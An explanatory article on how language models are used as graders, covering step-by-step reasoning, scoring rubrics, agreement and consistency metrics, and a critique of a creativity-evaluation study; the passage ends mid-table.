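# Step-by-step reasoning and scoring rubrics for language-model graders: what they improve, and how far they help in judging originality

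## How a language model is asked to grade, and how its grades are checked

A large language model can grade text such as an essay, a summary or a research proposal. Given the text and an instruction, it returns a score, a label or a choice between two candidates. A model used this way is an LLM grader, though many papers call it an LLM judge. People use LLM graders mostly because human grading is slow and expensive.

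Guides to writing a grading prompt tend to recommend asking the model for step-by-step reasoning, an analysis of the work before the score. They also tend to recommend supplying a rubric, a written guide that lists what to assess and usually defines each score. A grader can change in ways that look like improvement but are not, so whether either technique makes the grades better depends on what "better" means.

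### One idea under four prompts

In an invented example, a city's suggestion box receives this idea: "Public libraries should lend umbrellas. You borrow one when it rains and hand it back at any branch." Someone wants a score from 1 to 5 for originality, meaning how far an idea differs from what already exists (papers on research ideas usually call this novelty). Here are four prompts, with made-up but plausible replies.

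| Prompt | Instruction added to the idea | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | Rate the originality of this idea from 1 to 5. Reply with the number only. | 4 |
| Reasons, then score | Discuss how original this idea is, then rate it from 1 to 5. | Some libraries lend tools, and umbrella rental exists. Joining them is a modest step. 3 |
| Rubric only | Rate originality. 1: already common. 3: a known idea in a new setting. 5: unlike anything in use. Reply with the number only. | 3 |
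| Rubric with reasons | The same rubric, then: discuss the idea against it before scoring. | Umbrella sharing exists, and libraries already lend objects, so the setting is barely new. 2 |

The score falls from 4 to 2, but the drop alone doesn't show which score is right. The longer prompts may have made the grader more accurate, or only stricter. To find out, researchers would need to have experts score many ideas and compare those scores with the grader's.

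The sentence attached to each number in the rubric is called a score description. This rubric has a single dimension, originality; a longer one might score logic and clarity separately. Designers often want orthogonal dimensions, where the score on one does not influence the score on another. The usual obstacle is halo, where an overall impression or the score on one dimension influences the other scores. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) trace rubrics to educational measurement and sort them by level of detail. A holistic rubric produces one overall judgment, an analytic rubric produces a score for each dimension, and an atomic rubric produces answers to a list of yes-or-no checks.

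Prompts in published experiments are longer than the ones in the table but have the same parts. *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) lists a description of the task, a definition of the quality with its criteria, the text itself, and a request for the rating. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, add a reference answer that deserves a 5. Their template describes each of the five scores and requires written feedback followed by a whole-number score. They also removed the criteria, the reasoning, or both, which, together with the full template, gives the same four combinations as the umbrella example.

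### Scoring one text or comparing two

The umbrella prompts are pointwise, meaning that the model receives one text and gives it one score. In pairwise grading, the model receives two texts and picks the better one or declares a tie. Step-by-step reasoning and rubrics can be used in either format. *JudgeBench* (2024), for instance, includes one pairwise grader that states only its preference and another that first writes its own answer, then analyses both candidates and decides.

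Pairwise and pointwise grading both have drawbacks. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, point out that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates; twenty texts make 190 pairs. Pointwise scores avoid this, but they may miss fine differences and are likely to shift more when someone changes the underlying model. Pairwise graders also tend to favor an answer because of its position. When Zheng and colleagues showed graders two similar answers and then reversed the order, GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in only 23.8%. To correct for this, they ran every comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won both times.

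### Where the two techniques came from

Step-by-step reasoning was first used to solve problems, not to grade answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put worked examples with intermediate steps into the prompt, using eight for most of the arithmetic tests. This more than doubled the largest models' success rate on a set of school mathematics problems. In their view, it worked because written steps let a model break a problem into parts and spend more computation on problems that need more steps. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that a plain instruction to think step by step, without worked examples, can produce the same behaviour.

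Wei and colleagues found that reasoning placed after the answer did about as well as no reasoning, which is why graders are advised to write their reasons before the score. They also found that the gain from reasoning was very small or negative on problems that take a single step. Grading a paragraph could resemble either a single-step or a multi-step problem, and in several later experiments reasoning did not help.

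Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 would approve wrong answers to mathematics questions it could solve by itself, apparently because the answers it was shown misled it. To address this, they brought step-by-step reasoning to grading, telling the grader to solve each question independently before comparing the answers. On ten questions, each judged in both orders, wrong gradings fell from 14 of 20 to 6, and to 3 when the prompt included a solution that the model had generated separately. The test was small and used questions with a correct answer, which is a different task from judging originality. The default prompt also already asked for a short explanation, so the test didn't compare reasoning with no reasoning.

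*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduces written criteria in its method for grading summaries and dialogue. The prompt defines a quality such as coherence, and the model expands the definition into a list of evaluation steps (read the article, compare the summary with it, assign a score). Liu and colleagues reason that some criteria need more guidance than a definition gives, and that writing the steps by hand takes time. They call the list a chain of thought, but the steps are generic because the model writes them from the criteria before it receives any summary. The prompt ends with a form for scores only, so the grader never writes an analysis of the particular summary.

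With GPT-4, the average correlation between G-Eval's scores and human ratings of summaries was 0.514. It was 0.500 without the generated steps and 0.479 without the description. In a paper on grading, "chain of thought" may mean an analysis of the text, an independent solution to the question, or a list of general instructions, and a result for one may not apply to the others.

Since late 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length before they answer, whatever the prompt. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples. Such a model still reasons when the prompt asks only for a score, though often out of the user's view. If the prompt asks it to explain first, it writes a second analysis after the built-in one. To compare grading with and without reasoning, an experimenter has to turn off the built-in reasoning, where the developer allows it, or use a model that doesn't have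 it.

### Severity and discrimination

Severity is how high or low a grader scores on average compared with human experts. It is measured by the grader's score minus the expert's, averaged over all the texts. Discrimination is how well the scores separate better work from worse, regardless of how high or low they are overall. Researchers measure it by the correlation with expert scores, or by pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the grader prefers the text that the experts prefer. Guessing gives a correlation near 0 and, without ties, a pairwise accuracy near 50%.

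A model from educational measurement keeps the two properties apart. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to summaries scored from 1 to 5. For any two neighbouring scores, c and c + 1,

log [ P(c + 1) / P(c) ] = θ − ρ − δ − τ

where θ is the quality of the summary, ρ the severity of the rater, δ the difficulty of earning high marks on that dimension, and τ the difficulty of the step from c to c + 1. A larger ρ lowers the odds of the higher score by the same factor for every summary. The ranking by quality, θ, stays where it was.

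The separation is large in practice. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models score 977 Portuguese practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. The most lenient averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest 189 below, a spread of 219 points. Yet the correlations with human scores all lay between .47 and .56. Anyone choosing a grader by correlation alone would have found the twelve nearly interchangeable. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports the average size of the errors beside the correlations for this reason: a grader with a constant offset can keep a high correlation while sitting far from the human scale. (The average size of the errors ignores their direction, so it cannot by itself distinguish a strict grader from an erratic one. The signed average gap can.)

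Graders' severity can also vary with the quality of the essay. Sunkavalli found that on two of four sets of English essays, the graders were harsher, relative to humans, on strong essays than on weak ones. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. When severity varies with quality, changing every score by the same amount will not correct the scores.

Papers often report a grader's agreement with humans, meaning how closely its scores or choices match theirs, as a single figure. That figure needs to be compared with how often humans agree with one another. In the first-turn comparisons of Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of pairs with ties excluded, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. With ties included, the rates were 66% and 63%. Excluding ties raised both rates by at least 18 points, far more than the 3- or 4-point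 gap between them.

### When the grade is a label

Some graders sort texts into classes, and then the basic tool is a confusion matrix, a table of verdicts against the truth. Suppose the label is "original", and take the counts from a worked example by Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*:

| | Grader: original | Grader: not original |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: original | 40 | 10 |
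| Experts: not original | 20 | 30 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match (70 of 100, or 0.70). Precision is the share of ideas the grader labeled original that the experts also labeled original (40 of 60, or 0.67). Recall is the share of ideas the experts labeled original that the grader also labeled original (40 of 50, or 0.80). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.73 here. It is high only when both are fairly high.

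A grader's severity also affects these numbers. A grader that labelled all 100 ideas original would have perfect recall, a precision of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.67. A strict grader that picked only 20 ideas and got 18 right would have an F1 of 0.51, even though only its labels help distinguish original ideas from unoriginal ones. So if F1 rises after a prompt change, the grader may only have become more generous. Accuracy can mislead when few ideas are original. If experts call just 10 ideas in 100 original, a grader that never uses the label is 90% accurate. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, is 0 for that grader and 0.40 for the table above.

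### Consistency, and being consistently wrong

Consistency is the extent to which a grader gives the same verdict when asked again in the same or equivalent words. It differs from score revision, in which the grader changes its score after further dialogue, reflection, feedback or challenge has given it new text to work from.

The usual measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. As Yamauchi and colleagues explain, 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means random scoring and a negative value means systematic disagreement. The correction for chance matters most when most texts get the same verdict. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) describe two raters who both give one label to 95% of texts. They would agree by chance on 90.5% of texts (0.95² + 0.05²), so an observed agreement of 90% is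 slightly worse than chance. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports this pattern in actual language-model graders, with high raw agreement but coefficients near zero.

Haldar and Hockenmaier had three models judge whether a summary was faithful to its source, running each model three times with identical prompts and settings. The alphas for agreement across runs were 0.33, 0.63 and 0.79, all below the 0.8 that researchers commonly accept as good. They were lower, from 0.27 to 0.56, when the models chose the better of two conversations.

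Researchers also compute alpha between different graders. This alpha reflects differences both in how strict the graders are and in how they rank the texts, so two graders who rank texts identically but score them a point apart count as disagreeing. Comparing alpha with a rank correlation helps to separate the two effects. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, the two figures were nearly identical, so where agreement between its three graders was low, differences in strictness alone did not explain it.

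High consistency is not evidence that a grader is right. A program that marked essays by length would return the same scores every time, with an alpha of 1 on any varied set of essays, while measuring the wrong thing. The same holds for language models. Much of the variation between their runs comes from random sampling of words, which a user can turn off. When Haldar and Hockenmaier turned it off on the faithfulness task, accuracy averaged over faithful and unfaithful summaries fell slightly, from 59.1% to 58.4% for one model, from 69.8% to 69.3% for another and from 79.4% to 79.2% for the third. With sampling on, taking the majority verdict of three runs raised accuracy one to three points above either figure.

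Averaging removes random error but not bias, which is why Sunkavalli found that repeated calls made essay scores stable without making them accurate. When Zheng and colleagues added three sample judgments to the prompt, the share of GPT-4's verdicts that stayed the same after the answers swapped positions rose from 65% to 77.5%. They still kept the original prompt for their main experiments, partly because "high consistency may not imply high accuracy".

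## One demonstration examined: a creativity study that used both techniques

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, tested whether automatic measures can distinguish creative texts from uncreative ones. One of their four measures was an LLM grader prompted to reason step by step and use a rubric. The other three analyze a text's wording: perplexity, which reflects how poorly a language model predicts the text; an index of how much of the wording also occurs on the web; and a count of recurring grammatical patterns.

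Lu and colleagues argue that step-by-step reasoning and scoring rubrics both improve an LLM grader. Their evidence for reasoning includes an example in which the model lowered its own scores, which they read as self-correction. However, the grader's measured performance with their best prompt was much weaker than the example suggests.

### Three sets of texts

The film plots come from an earlier paper, *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected 819 synopses of recent English-language films from Wikipedia, leaving out well-known films that a model might have memorised. They changed the names in each title and opening, then had GPT-4 write its own synopsis from the altered title, opening and genre. In one pair, both plots begin with an unlucky orphan who has to leave her foster home. In the human version,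 she follows a talking cat into a land where creatures manufacture luck. In GPT-4's version, a fortune teller promises her better luck if she wrestles a pig and sings opera in a chicken suit.

Lu and colleagues label the human plots creative and the machine plots uncreative, so the labels record who wrote each plot. To check the labels, they showed 100 pairs to 18 trained annotators, with at least two annotators for each pair. The annotators preferred the human plot in 88 pairs and the machine plot in 12. The labels are therefore reasonable for the set as a whole but wrong for some plots. A grader with exactly the annotators' taste would disagree with the labels in about one pair in eight.

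The second set draws on *MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), a collection of household puzzles. GPT-4 wrote the problems in stages, ruling out the obvious solution and then adding useless objects. Three people checked each problem. Of the 1,306 that could be solved, 1,073 required using an object in a way its makers did not intend. Lu and colleagues pair problems with written solutions and label the pairs unconventional or conventional. Their conventional example is putting papers in a plastic bag to keep them dry. Their unconventional one is hiding a dog's pill in a piece of bread and shaking the bread in a lidded cup, which a reader could easily call conventional too. The original checkers judged what a problem requires, which differs somewhat from how inventive a particular solution is.

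For research ideas, Lu and colleagues used introductions of papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a large machine-learning conference that accepted 2,185 of 7,262 submissions. They counted accepted papers as creative and rejected papers as uncreative. Since reviewers also reject papers for weak methods or poor writing, they sorted the papers into 16 groups by the reviewers' average scores for soundness and presentation, then drew equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers from each group, for a total of 513 of each. Within a group, the main remaining difference between accepted and rejected papers should be the score for contribution.

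Even after matching, acceptance is a weak proxy for originality. Reviewers' contribution scores also cover the importance of the question and the value of the results, so a useful but unoriginal paper can score well. The decision is also noisy. In the data that Lu and colleagues released, one accepted paper has an average contribution score of 2.4 out of 4, while a rejected one has 3.0. Four reviewers of another rejected paper gave it a 4, a 3, a 2 and a 1. *PaperScorer* (2026), which tests how well a paper's text predicts acceptance, describes the final decision as a mixture of signal from the paper and noise from the reviewing. Its models did well on papers with very high or very low ratings but stayed near chance on those in the middle. Matching probably also makes the task harder, because it removes much of what separates a clear acceptance from a clear rejection.

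Lu and colleagues report annotator agreement of 73%. Their annotators chose between two texts, so guessing would give 50% agreement. Since the annotators disagreed roughly a quarter of the time, nobody should expect a grader to score close to 100%.

### The prompts

For each kind of text, Lu and colleagues wrote a sequence of messages that starts with analysis and ends with scores. They used two messages for film plots. In the first, they asked for the strengths and weaknesses of the plot's background setup, logic, development and originality, with guiding questions such as how predictable the plot is. In the second, they gave a rubric describing every score from 1 to 5 on each dimension. On originality, 1 means a highly predictable or derivative plot, 3 a balance of familiar and fresh ideas, and 5 a plot that is surprising or inspiring throughout. They also used two messages for the puzzles,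 with problem difficulty, unconventionality and efficiency as the dimensions.

Research introductions take three messages:

1. The model is to act as a reviewer for a top conference with an acceptance rate of "only around 20-30%", and to assess the paper's strengths and weaknesses, covering originality, quality, clarity, significance and limitations.
2. The model is to analyse soundness, presentation, contribution and overall merit, using a rubric that describes the scores. The first three dimensions run from 1 to 4 and the overall score from 1 to 10.
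3. The model is to give the scores. This message calls it a rigorous reviewer and puts the acceptance rate at no more than 30%.

All three sequences end with an instruction to keep the dimensions orthogonal. For plots, the example is that a unique background should not affect the score for originality or development. The rubrics make this hard to follow. Background setup and originality both measure how unusual something is, so an honest grader would often score them alike. In the research rubric, the instruction also covers the overall score, which can't be independent of soundness and contribution because its descriptions are based on technical quality and impact.

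An instruction is also a weak safeguard against halo. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a stronger one, in which the model scores each dimension in a separate call, without access to its other scores. Researchers have to test the scores to find out whether the dimensions stay separate in practice.

### An informal comparison of seven prompts

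Lu and colleagues chose this design after trying seven kinds of prompt on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An appendix describes what they noticed.

| Prompt | What Lu and colleagues report |
|---|---|
| Direct question | Verdicts often lack depth or fail to separate texts |
| One or two creative and uncreative examples | No improvement |
| Score descriptions for novelty alone | Scores bunch in the middle and upper range; sometimes nearly every text gets the same score |
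| A role with constraints | No better separation; contribution scores look the same as with novelty descriptions |
| Rubric with several dimensions | Contribution separates better from presentation and soundness |
| Analysis of strengths and weaknesses, then scores | Performance improves |
| Rubric and analysis together | Best performance |

The comparison is a useful record of what experienced users saw, but it is weak evidence about cause because Lu and colleagues give accuracy figures only for the combined prompt, not the other six. A reader can't tell by how much the combined prompt beat the direct question, or whether "better" refers to discrimination or to scores that looked more plausible.

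Lu and colleagues found that simply instructing the model did not make its judgments more discriminating. Their final prompts for plots and research papers still call the model a rigorous reviewer (see the row on roles), and the research prompt also gives an acceptance rate. Those two prompts combine at least four ingredients (analysis, rubric, role and orthogonality instruction), and a good result could come from any of them.

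### The score that fell

Lu and colleagues illustrate the effect of step-by-step reasoning with a dialogue about one research paper. In the third round, Claude changed its scores as follows.

| Dimension | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness (1 to 4) | 3.5 | 3 |
| Presentation (1 to 4) | 3 | 3 |
| Contribution (1 to 4) | 3.5 | 3 |
| Overall (1 to 10) | 7 | 6 |

Claude explained that "for a conference with only 30% acceptance rate, I must be stringent". It added that the paper was valuable but did not appear to be a breakthrough, and settled on "Weak Accept". Lu and colleagues conclude that the model can correct itself and adjust its assessment to the context and constraints it is given.

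The second half of that conclusion is fair. Claude received a constraint and adjusted to it. The claim of self-correction needs more evidence, because a correction has to bring the score closer to some standard. The natural standard would be the human reviewers' scores for the paper. Lu and colleagues had such scores for every paper in their set but report none beside the example. Lowering the overall score from 7 to 6 was an improvement if the reviewers averaged 5, but it moved Claude further from them if they averaged 8.

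The stated reason also came from the prompt. The appendix prints all three messages for research papers, and the third calls the model a rigorous reviewer and caps the acceptance rate at 30%. The first message had already given a rate of 20 to 30%. If the third round of dialogue is the reply to the third message, Claude became stricter immediately after being told to be strict and gave that instruction as its reason, so it may not have found any fault in its earlier analysis.

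Several details of the change fit this simpler account. Three scores fell, one stayed the same and none rose. Soundness dropped by half a point, although the explanation, as quoted, contains no technical objection. A low acceptance rate might justify a lower overall score, but it has no bearing on whether a paper's claims have enough support. If the acceptance rate lowered the soundness score, then one general impression affected several scores in a reply that was supposed to judge each dimension separately. Contribution may have fallen from 3.5 to 3 only because the rubric lists whole numbers for contribution, while it lists half points for soundness.

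If the third message made Claude equally strict on every paper, it would not help Claude tell better papers from worse ones. In this case the recommendation was still to accept, since 7 is an "Accept" on the rubric and 6 is a "Weak Accept".

The acceptance rate in the prompt does not suit the test either. ICLR accepted about 30% of its submissions, but Lu and colleagues built a set in which half the papers were accepted. A grader that ranked this set perfectly and then accepted only the top 30%, as the prompt implies it should, would reject two-fifths of the accepted papers and reach an accuracy of 80%. (It could hardly apply the quota anyway, because it reads one paper at a time and has no idea how good the others are.)

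A single example also can't show how often Claude revised its scores, or how often it raised them. A proper test would have Claude score the same papers with and without the sentence about acceptance rates, then compare both sets of scores with the reviewers'. Other researchers have studied score revision in controlled tests like this.

### How well the best prompt worked

Lu and colleagues report their main results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the graders they tried. For film plots, they counted an originality score of 4 or more as "original". The grader correctly labelled 3 of the 150 creative plots, and its overall accuracy was 0.51. The set was evenly split, so labelling every plot unoriginal would have given an accuracy of 0.50.

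This number depends heavily on how severely the grader scores, so it does not by itself show a complete failure to discriminate. When Lu and colleagues had the grader score Wikipedia synopses in a separate check, it gave them an average of 2.85, with a standard deviation of 0.79. If those scores are on the same five-point scale, the bar of 4 was almost one and a half standard deviations above the average human-written plot, and nearly every plot would fall below it, whoever wrote it. A grader could score every human plot half a point above its machine-written counterpart and still fail this test. Pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the grader scores the human plot higher, would measure discrimination directly.

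A smaller trial on 60 plots compared four models using the same prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an accuracy of 0.57, o3-mini 0.55, o1 0.53 and GPT-4o 0.52. The best and worst models differed by only three plots. The two models with built-in reasoning, o1 and o3-mini, did no better than the others, so a lack of reasoning probably wasn't the main limit on accuracy.

For Claude, Lu and colleagues also give a precision of 0.77, a recall of 0.57 and an F1 of 0.47. These figures fit an average over both classes, but not the creative class alone, where that precision and recall would produce an F1 of 0.66. If the 60 plots were evenly split, all of Claude's figures match a grader that labelled all 30 uncreative plots correctly and found 4 of the 30 creative ones. Recall on the creative plots would then be about 0.13, far below the reported 0.57 and close to the pattern in the larger set.

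Accuracy on research papers was 0.54, and for these Lu and colleagues also report correlations. Claude's contribution scores had a correlation of 0.159 with those of the human reviewers. The highest correlation for any model on any dimension was 0.234, for GPT-4o on contribution. Squaring these figures shows that Claude's scores account for about 2.5% of the variation in reviewers' scores, and GPT-4o's for about 5.5%. Uniformly strict grading would not lower a correlation, so this is much better evidence of poor discrimination than the result on plots.

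Some of the weakness may come from the test, in which the grader saw only an introduction, while the reviewers had the whole paper and often disagreed among themselves. The matching may also have narrowed the range of quality, which tends to lower a correlation. But *Paper Circle* (2026) reports similar figures without that matching. Four open-weight models scored 50 papers from the same conference, chosen to cover a broad range of ratings, and their scores' correlations with the reviewers' ratings were generally below 0.25.

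Models did better in a later comparison, *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), in which three of them rated 200 accepted and 100 rejected ICLR papers. All three gave accepted papers a median rating two points higher than rejected ones (6 and 4 for the OpenAI model and Claude, 8 and 6 for Gemini). The two groups differed in soundness, presentation and everything else that reviewers care about, whereas Lu and colleagues had deliberately matched their papers on two of those qualities. A plausible reading is that models can often recognise a generally stronger paper but have much more trouble when contribution is the main thing left to judge. The models were also newer, so it's unclear from the two studies how much of the difference is due to the matching.

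Lu and colleagues also point out that their best grader could have learned from its training data which papers were accepted. They compared models on 74 papers from the 16 matched groups, checking whether accepted papers received higher average contribution scores than rejected ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest to the human decisions, but its training data run to October 2024, months after the decisions were public. Claude 3 Haiku, whose training data end before the conference, gave both accepted and rejected papers an average of 4.00, the top score, in almost every group.

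### A changed word and a repeated question

Lu and colleagues tested whether the wording of the question changes the grader's verdicts on the puzzles. They asked whether a solution was "unconventional" instead of "conventional". In about 20% of cases, the model contradicted its earlier verdict, calling the same solution both conventional and unconventional. The printed rubric prompt contains no such yes-or-no question, so this test may have used a simpler prompt. If so, the result shows a weakness in the model but not whether the rubric fixes it.

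The grader also favoured one label on the puzzles, but Lu and colleagues contradict themselves about which. In the text, they write that the model called too many solutions unconventional, but in the caption of the chart the text refers to, they write that the models tended to rate solutions as conventional. The result therefore can't show whether graders are too generous or too strict about unconventional ideas.

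Repeating the question caused more problems than rewording it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged 20 of the puzzle solutions three times each and gave the same verdict all three times for only 8 of them (40%). Five of those 8 verdicts were wrong, so the grader was both consistent and correct on 3 of the 20 solutions (15%).

A program that picked one of the two labels at random, without using the solution, and chose the first 72% of the time would give three matching verdicts in about 40% of cases (0.72³ + 0.28³). Twenty solutions are too few for a firm conclusion, and a different sample might have looked better. Still, random choice weighted toward one label would be enough to explain this level of consistency.

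The grader's scores were steadier when only the text changed. Lu and colleagues used three accounts of the same films, one from Wikipedia and two from spoiler websites. The average scores were 2.85, 2.85 and 2.65. They count this among the inconsistencies of all four measures, but a gap of 0.2 is only about a quarter of the standard deviation. The share of plots containing at least one of the common grammatical patterns was 70%, 85% and 5% for the same three versions. On this test the LLM grader was more consistent than the pattern count, although averages can hide changes in the scores of individual plots.

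Sensitivity to the prompt may also depend on the model and the task. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) used GPT-5 to grade the creativity of AI agents working on machine-learning engineering problems. Its scores correlated with human scores at 0.732, and the correlation stayed strong whichever part of the prompt the researchers removed. GPT-5 is newer than any model that Lu and colleagues tested. Its task was also easier, because the researchers gave it each agent's earlier attempts along with the new one. It could judge originality by comparing those texts, while Claude had to judge a plot or a paper against everything written before it.

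## Experiments that switch step-by-step reasoning on and off

Lu and colleagues changed several parts of their prompt at once, so their results can't isolate the effect of reasoning. A cleaner test is to have the same model grade the same texts on the same criteria, once with reasoning and once without. If one set of grades is closer to the experts', reasoning is the likely cause of the difference.

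Researchers can turn on or off either prompted reasoning, which a model writes because the instructions ask for it, or built-in reasoning, which some models do whatever the prompt says. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning Is Not Free* that developers of open models usually train built-in reasoning on problems with verifiable answers rather than on judging. It is therefore an open question whether a skill learned on mathematics and code carries over to grading.

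### Turning off built-in reasoning

Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models suit this test because the same model can run with or without step-by-step reasoning. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small versions, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The models had to pick the better of two answers to questions from RewardBench, a benchmark that labels one answer in each pair as better. They saw every pair in both orders. Being stricter with both answers does not help a grader pick the better one, so higher accuracy means that the grader is better at telling the two apart.

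The table gives the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter model in percent. The multilingual figures come from a random fifth of a 23-language version of the benchmark.

| Category | English, reasoning off | English, reasoning on | Multilingual, off | Multilingual, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.11 | 96.09 | 93.95 | 93.85 |
| Chat Hard | 60.09 | 78.78 | 56.47 | 67.34 |
| Safety | 84.19 | 87.70 | 78.58 | 83.01 |
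| Reasoning (mathematics and code) | 77.06 | 96.08 | 73.29 | 93.61 |
| Average | 79.11 | 89.66 | 75.57 | 84.45 |

The multilingual average rose by almost 9 points. Mathematics and code account for 57% of the gain and Chat Hard for 31%, while ordinary chat didn't improve. Chat Hard includes pairs in which the worse answer was deliberately written to look attractive, so the grader has to check each answer against the question.

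Reasoning did not make up for a model being too weak for the task. It raised the smallest Qwen3 model's score on mathematics and code by 19 points, but on Chat Hard and Safety the model scored below 50%, worse than guessing, with or without reasoning.

Jayarao and colleagues also counted how often reasoning changed a verdict for better or worse. On Chat Hard, the 4-billion-parameter model judged 22.5% of the pairs correctly only with reasoning and 4.0% correctly only without it. On ordinary chat, the figures were 2.7% and 1.8%, or about three verdicts improved for every two made worse. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, since the models sampled their words at random.

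Turning reasoning on also made the grader harder to mislead. When another model padded the worse answer with extra words, reasoning raised the share of verdicts that stayed the same from 73.9% to 83.5%. When the answers swapped places, it raised that share from 83.4% to 91.3%. Reasoning helped less against a false label naming the answer's author (91.2% to 93.2%), and on Chat Hard that label changed slightly more verdicts with reasoning than without.

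Jayarao and colleagues used different sampling settings for the two modes, as Qwen's developers recommend, but the difference is small and unlikely to explain a gain of 19 points. A more important problem is that the model probably wrote a short explanation even with reasoning switched off, since its output took 14% to 28% as much computation as in the other mode, far more than a one-letter verdict needs. The experiment may therefore have compared long reasoning with short reasoning rather than with none.

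Zhang and colleagues used the same prompt and sampling temperature with reasoning on and off, which removed the difference in sampling. They tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench. Reasoning again improved accuracy the most, relative to the extra computation, on mathematics and coding. It helped little on safety and knowledge questions, and in some cases it lowered accuracy. Larger models also had less room to improve because they were already more accurate without reasoning.

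### When checking helps and when it distracts

Zhang and colleagues then read individual cases to find out why the gains differed. Reasoning helped when the grader had to verify something, such as the intermediate steps of a calculation or whether an answer met several requirements at once. It was redundant when the better answer was obvious from surface features. It did harm when the model brought in considerations irrelevant to the question. To take an invented case, a grader comparing two answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" might consider which one gives more history and choose a longer answer that wrongly names Sydney.

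This explanation is only a hypothesis, because it rests on selected cases, but it fits both sets of results with Qwen3. The model had almost no room to improve on ordinary chat, where it was already right about 95% of the time, while a wrong step in a proof or program is easy to miss without working through it.

Zhang and colleagues put the idea to practical use with a router, a small neural network that receives the question and both answers and decides whether to turn reasoning on. If r is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, c is the cost of the verdict relative to one without reasoning, and C is the budget, then training looks for the rule that will

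maximise E[r] subject to E[c] ≤ C

where E is the average over the training questions. Since new questions may differ from those in training, the method also gives extra weight to the examples on which the router does badly or spends too much. On questions like those in training, the router spent about half of what constant reasoning costs, and its accuracy matched that of constant reasoning and often exceeded it. It could only exceed it if reasoning spoiled some verdicts that the model got right without it.

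The two teams report quite different figures for how much computation reasoning adds. Jayarao and colleagues found that reasoning took 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation with the 4-billion-parameter model. For the same model, Zhang and colleagues report 3.4 to 11.2 times as many tokens (the word pieces that a model reads and writes), depending on the dataset. Much of the gap arises because Jayarao and colleagues included the work of reading the prompt, which is the same in both modes, while Zhang and colleagues counted only the tokens that the model generated.

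### Asking for an explanation, or forbidding one

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested prompted reasoning more broadly in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, with much less encouraging results. They assembled JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with human judgments of qualities such as grammar, toxicity, translation quality and the soundness of an argument. (It is unrelated to JudgeBench, the set of answer pairs that Zhang and colleagues used.) Their standard prompt told the model not to explain its answer. In the other version, they replaced that instruction with "Let's think step by step" and allowed up to 1,000 tokens of output. They tested both prompts on nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1, all of which predate built-in reasoning.

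Step-by-step reasoning improved agreement with humans for some models and datasets but not others. On English-to-German translations, the correlation with human scores rose from 0.08 to 0.18 for the small Llama model, from 0.14 to 0.16 for the large one and from 0.17 to 0.20 for Mixtral 8x7B. Agreement with experts on the safety of chatbot conversations, measured by kappa, fell from −0.13 to −0.26 for the large Llama model and rose from −0.11 to −0.02 for Mixtral. For two of the three models tested, rewording the safety prompt without asking for reasoning changed kappa more than reasoning did.

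The values on safety are negative partly because the models graded severely. With the standard prompt, they tended to answer "unsafe" or "unsure" rather than "safe". Such a grader needs a different threshold, and writing an explanation before the verdict may not change the threshold it applies.

Companies may have updated the commercial models between the two conditions, since Bavaresco and colleagues ran the standard prompts in June 2024 and the reasoning prompts between October and December. They also replaced unusable replies with random labels, so a prompt that produced more usable replies could raise agreement without improving the judgments. These problems probably did not hide a large, general benefit, because the open-weight models, which did not change over those months, showed the same mixed pattern.

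Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured consistency instead of agreement. Their test, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each. The grader compares all 15 pairs of answers to a question in both orders and may declare a tie. The main measure is instability, the share of pairs whose verdict changes when the answers swap places. Another measure counts the fewest verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, so it detects a grader that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

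Six models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy version, while one capable model wrote all six answers in the hard version. Feng and colleagues first asked 13 graders to explain their verdicts before giving them, then repeated the test with a prompt that allowed only the verdict. The table shows instability in percent for some of the graders, where lower is better.

| Grader | Easy, explanation | Easy, verdict only | Hard, explanation | Hard, verdict only |
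|---|---|---|---|---|
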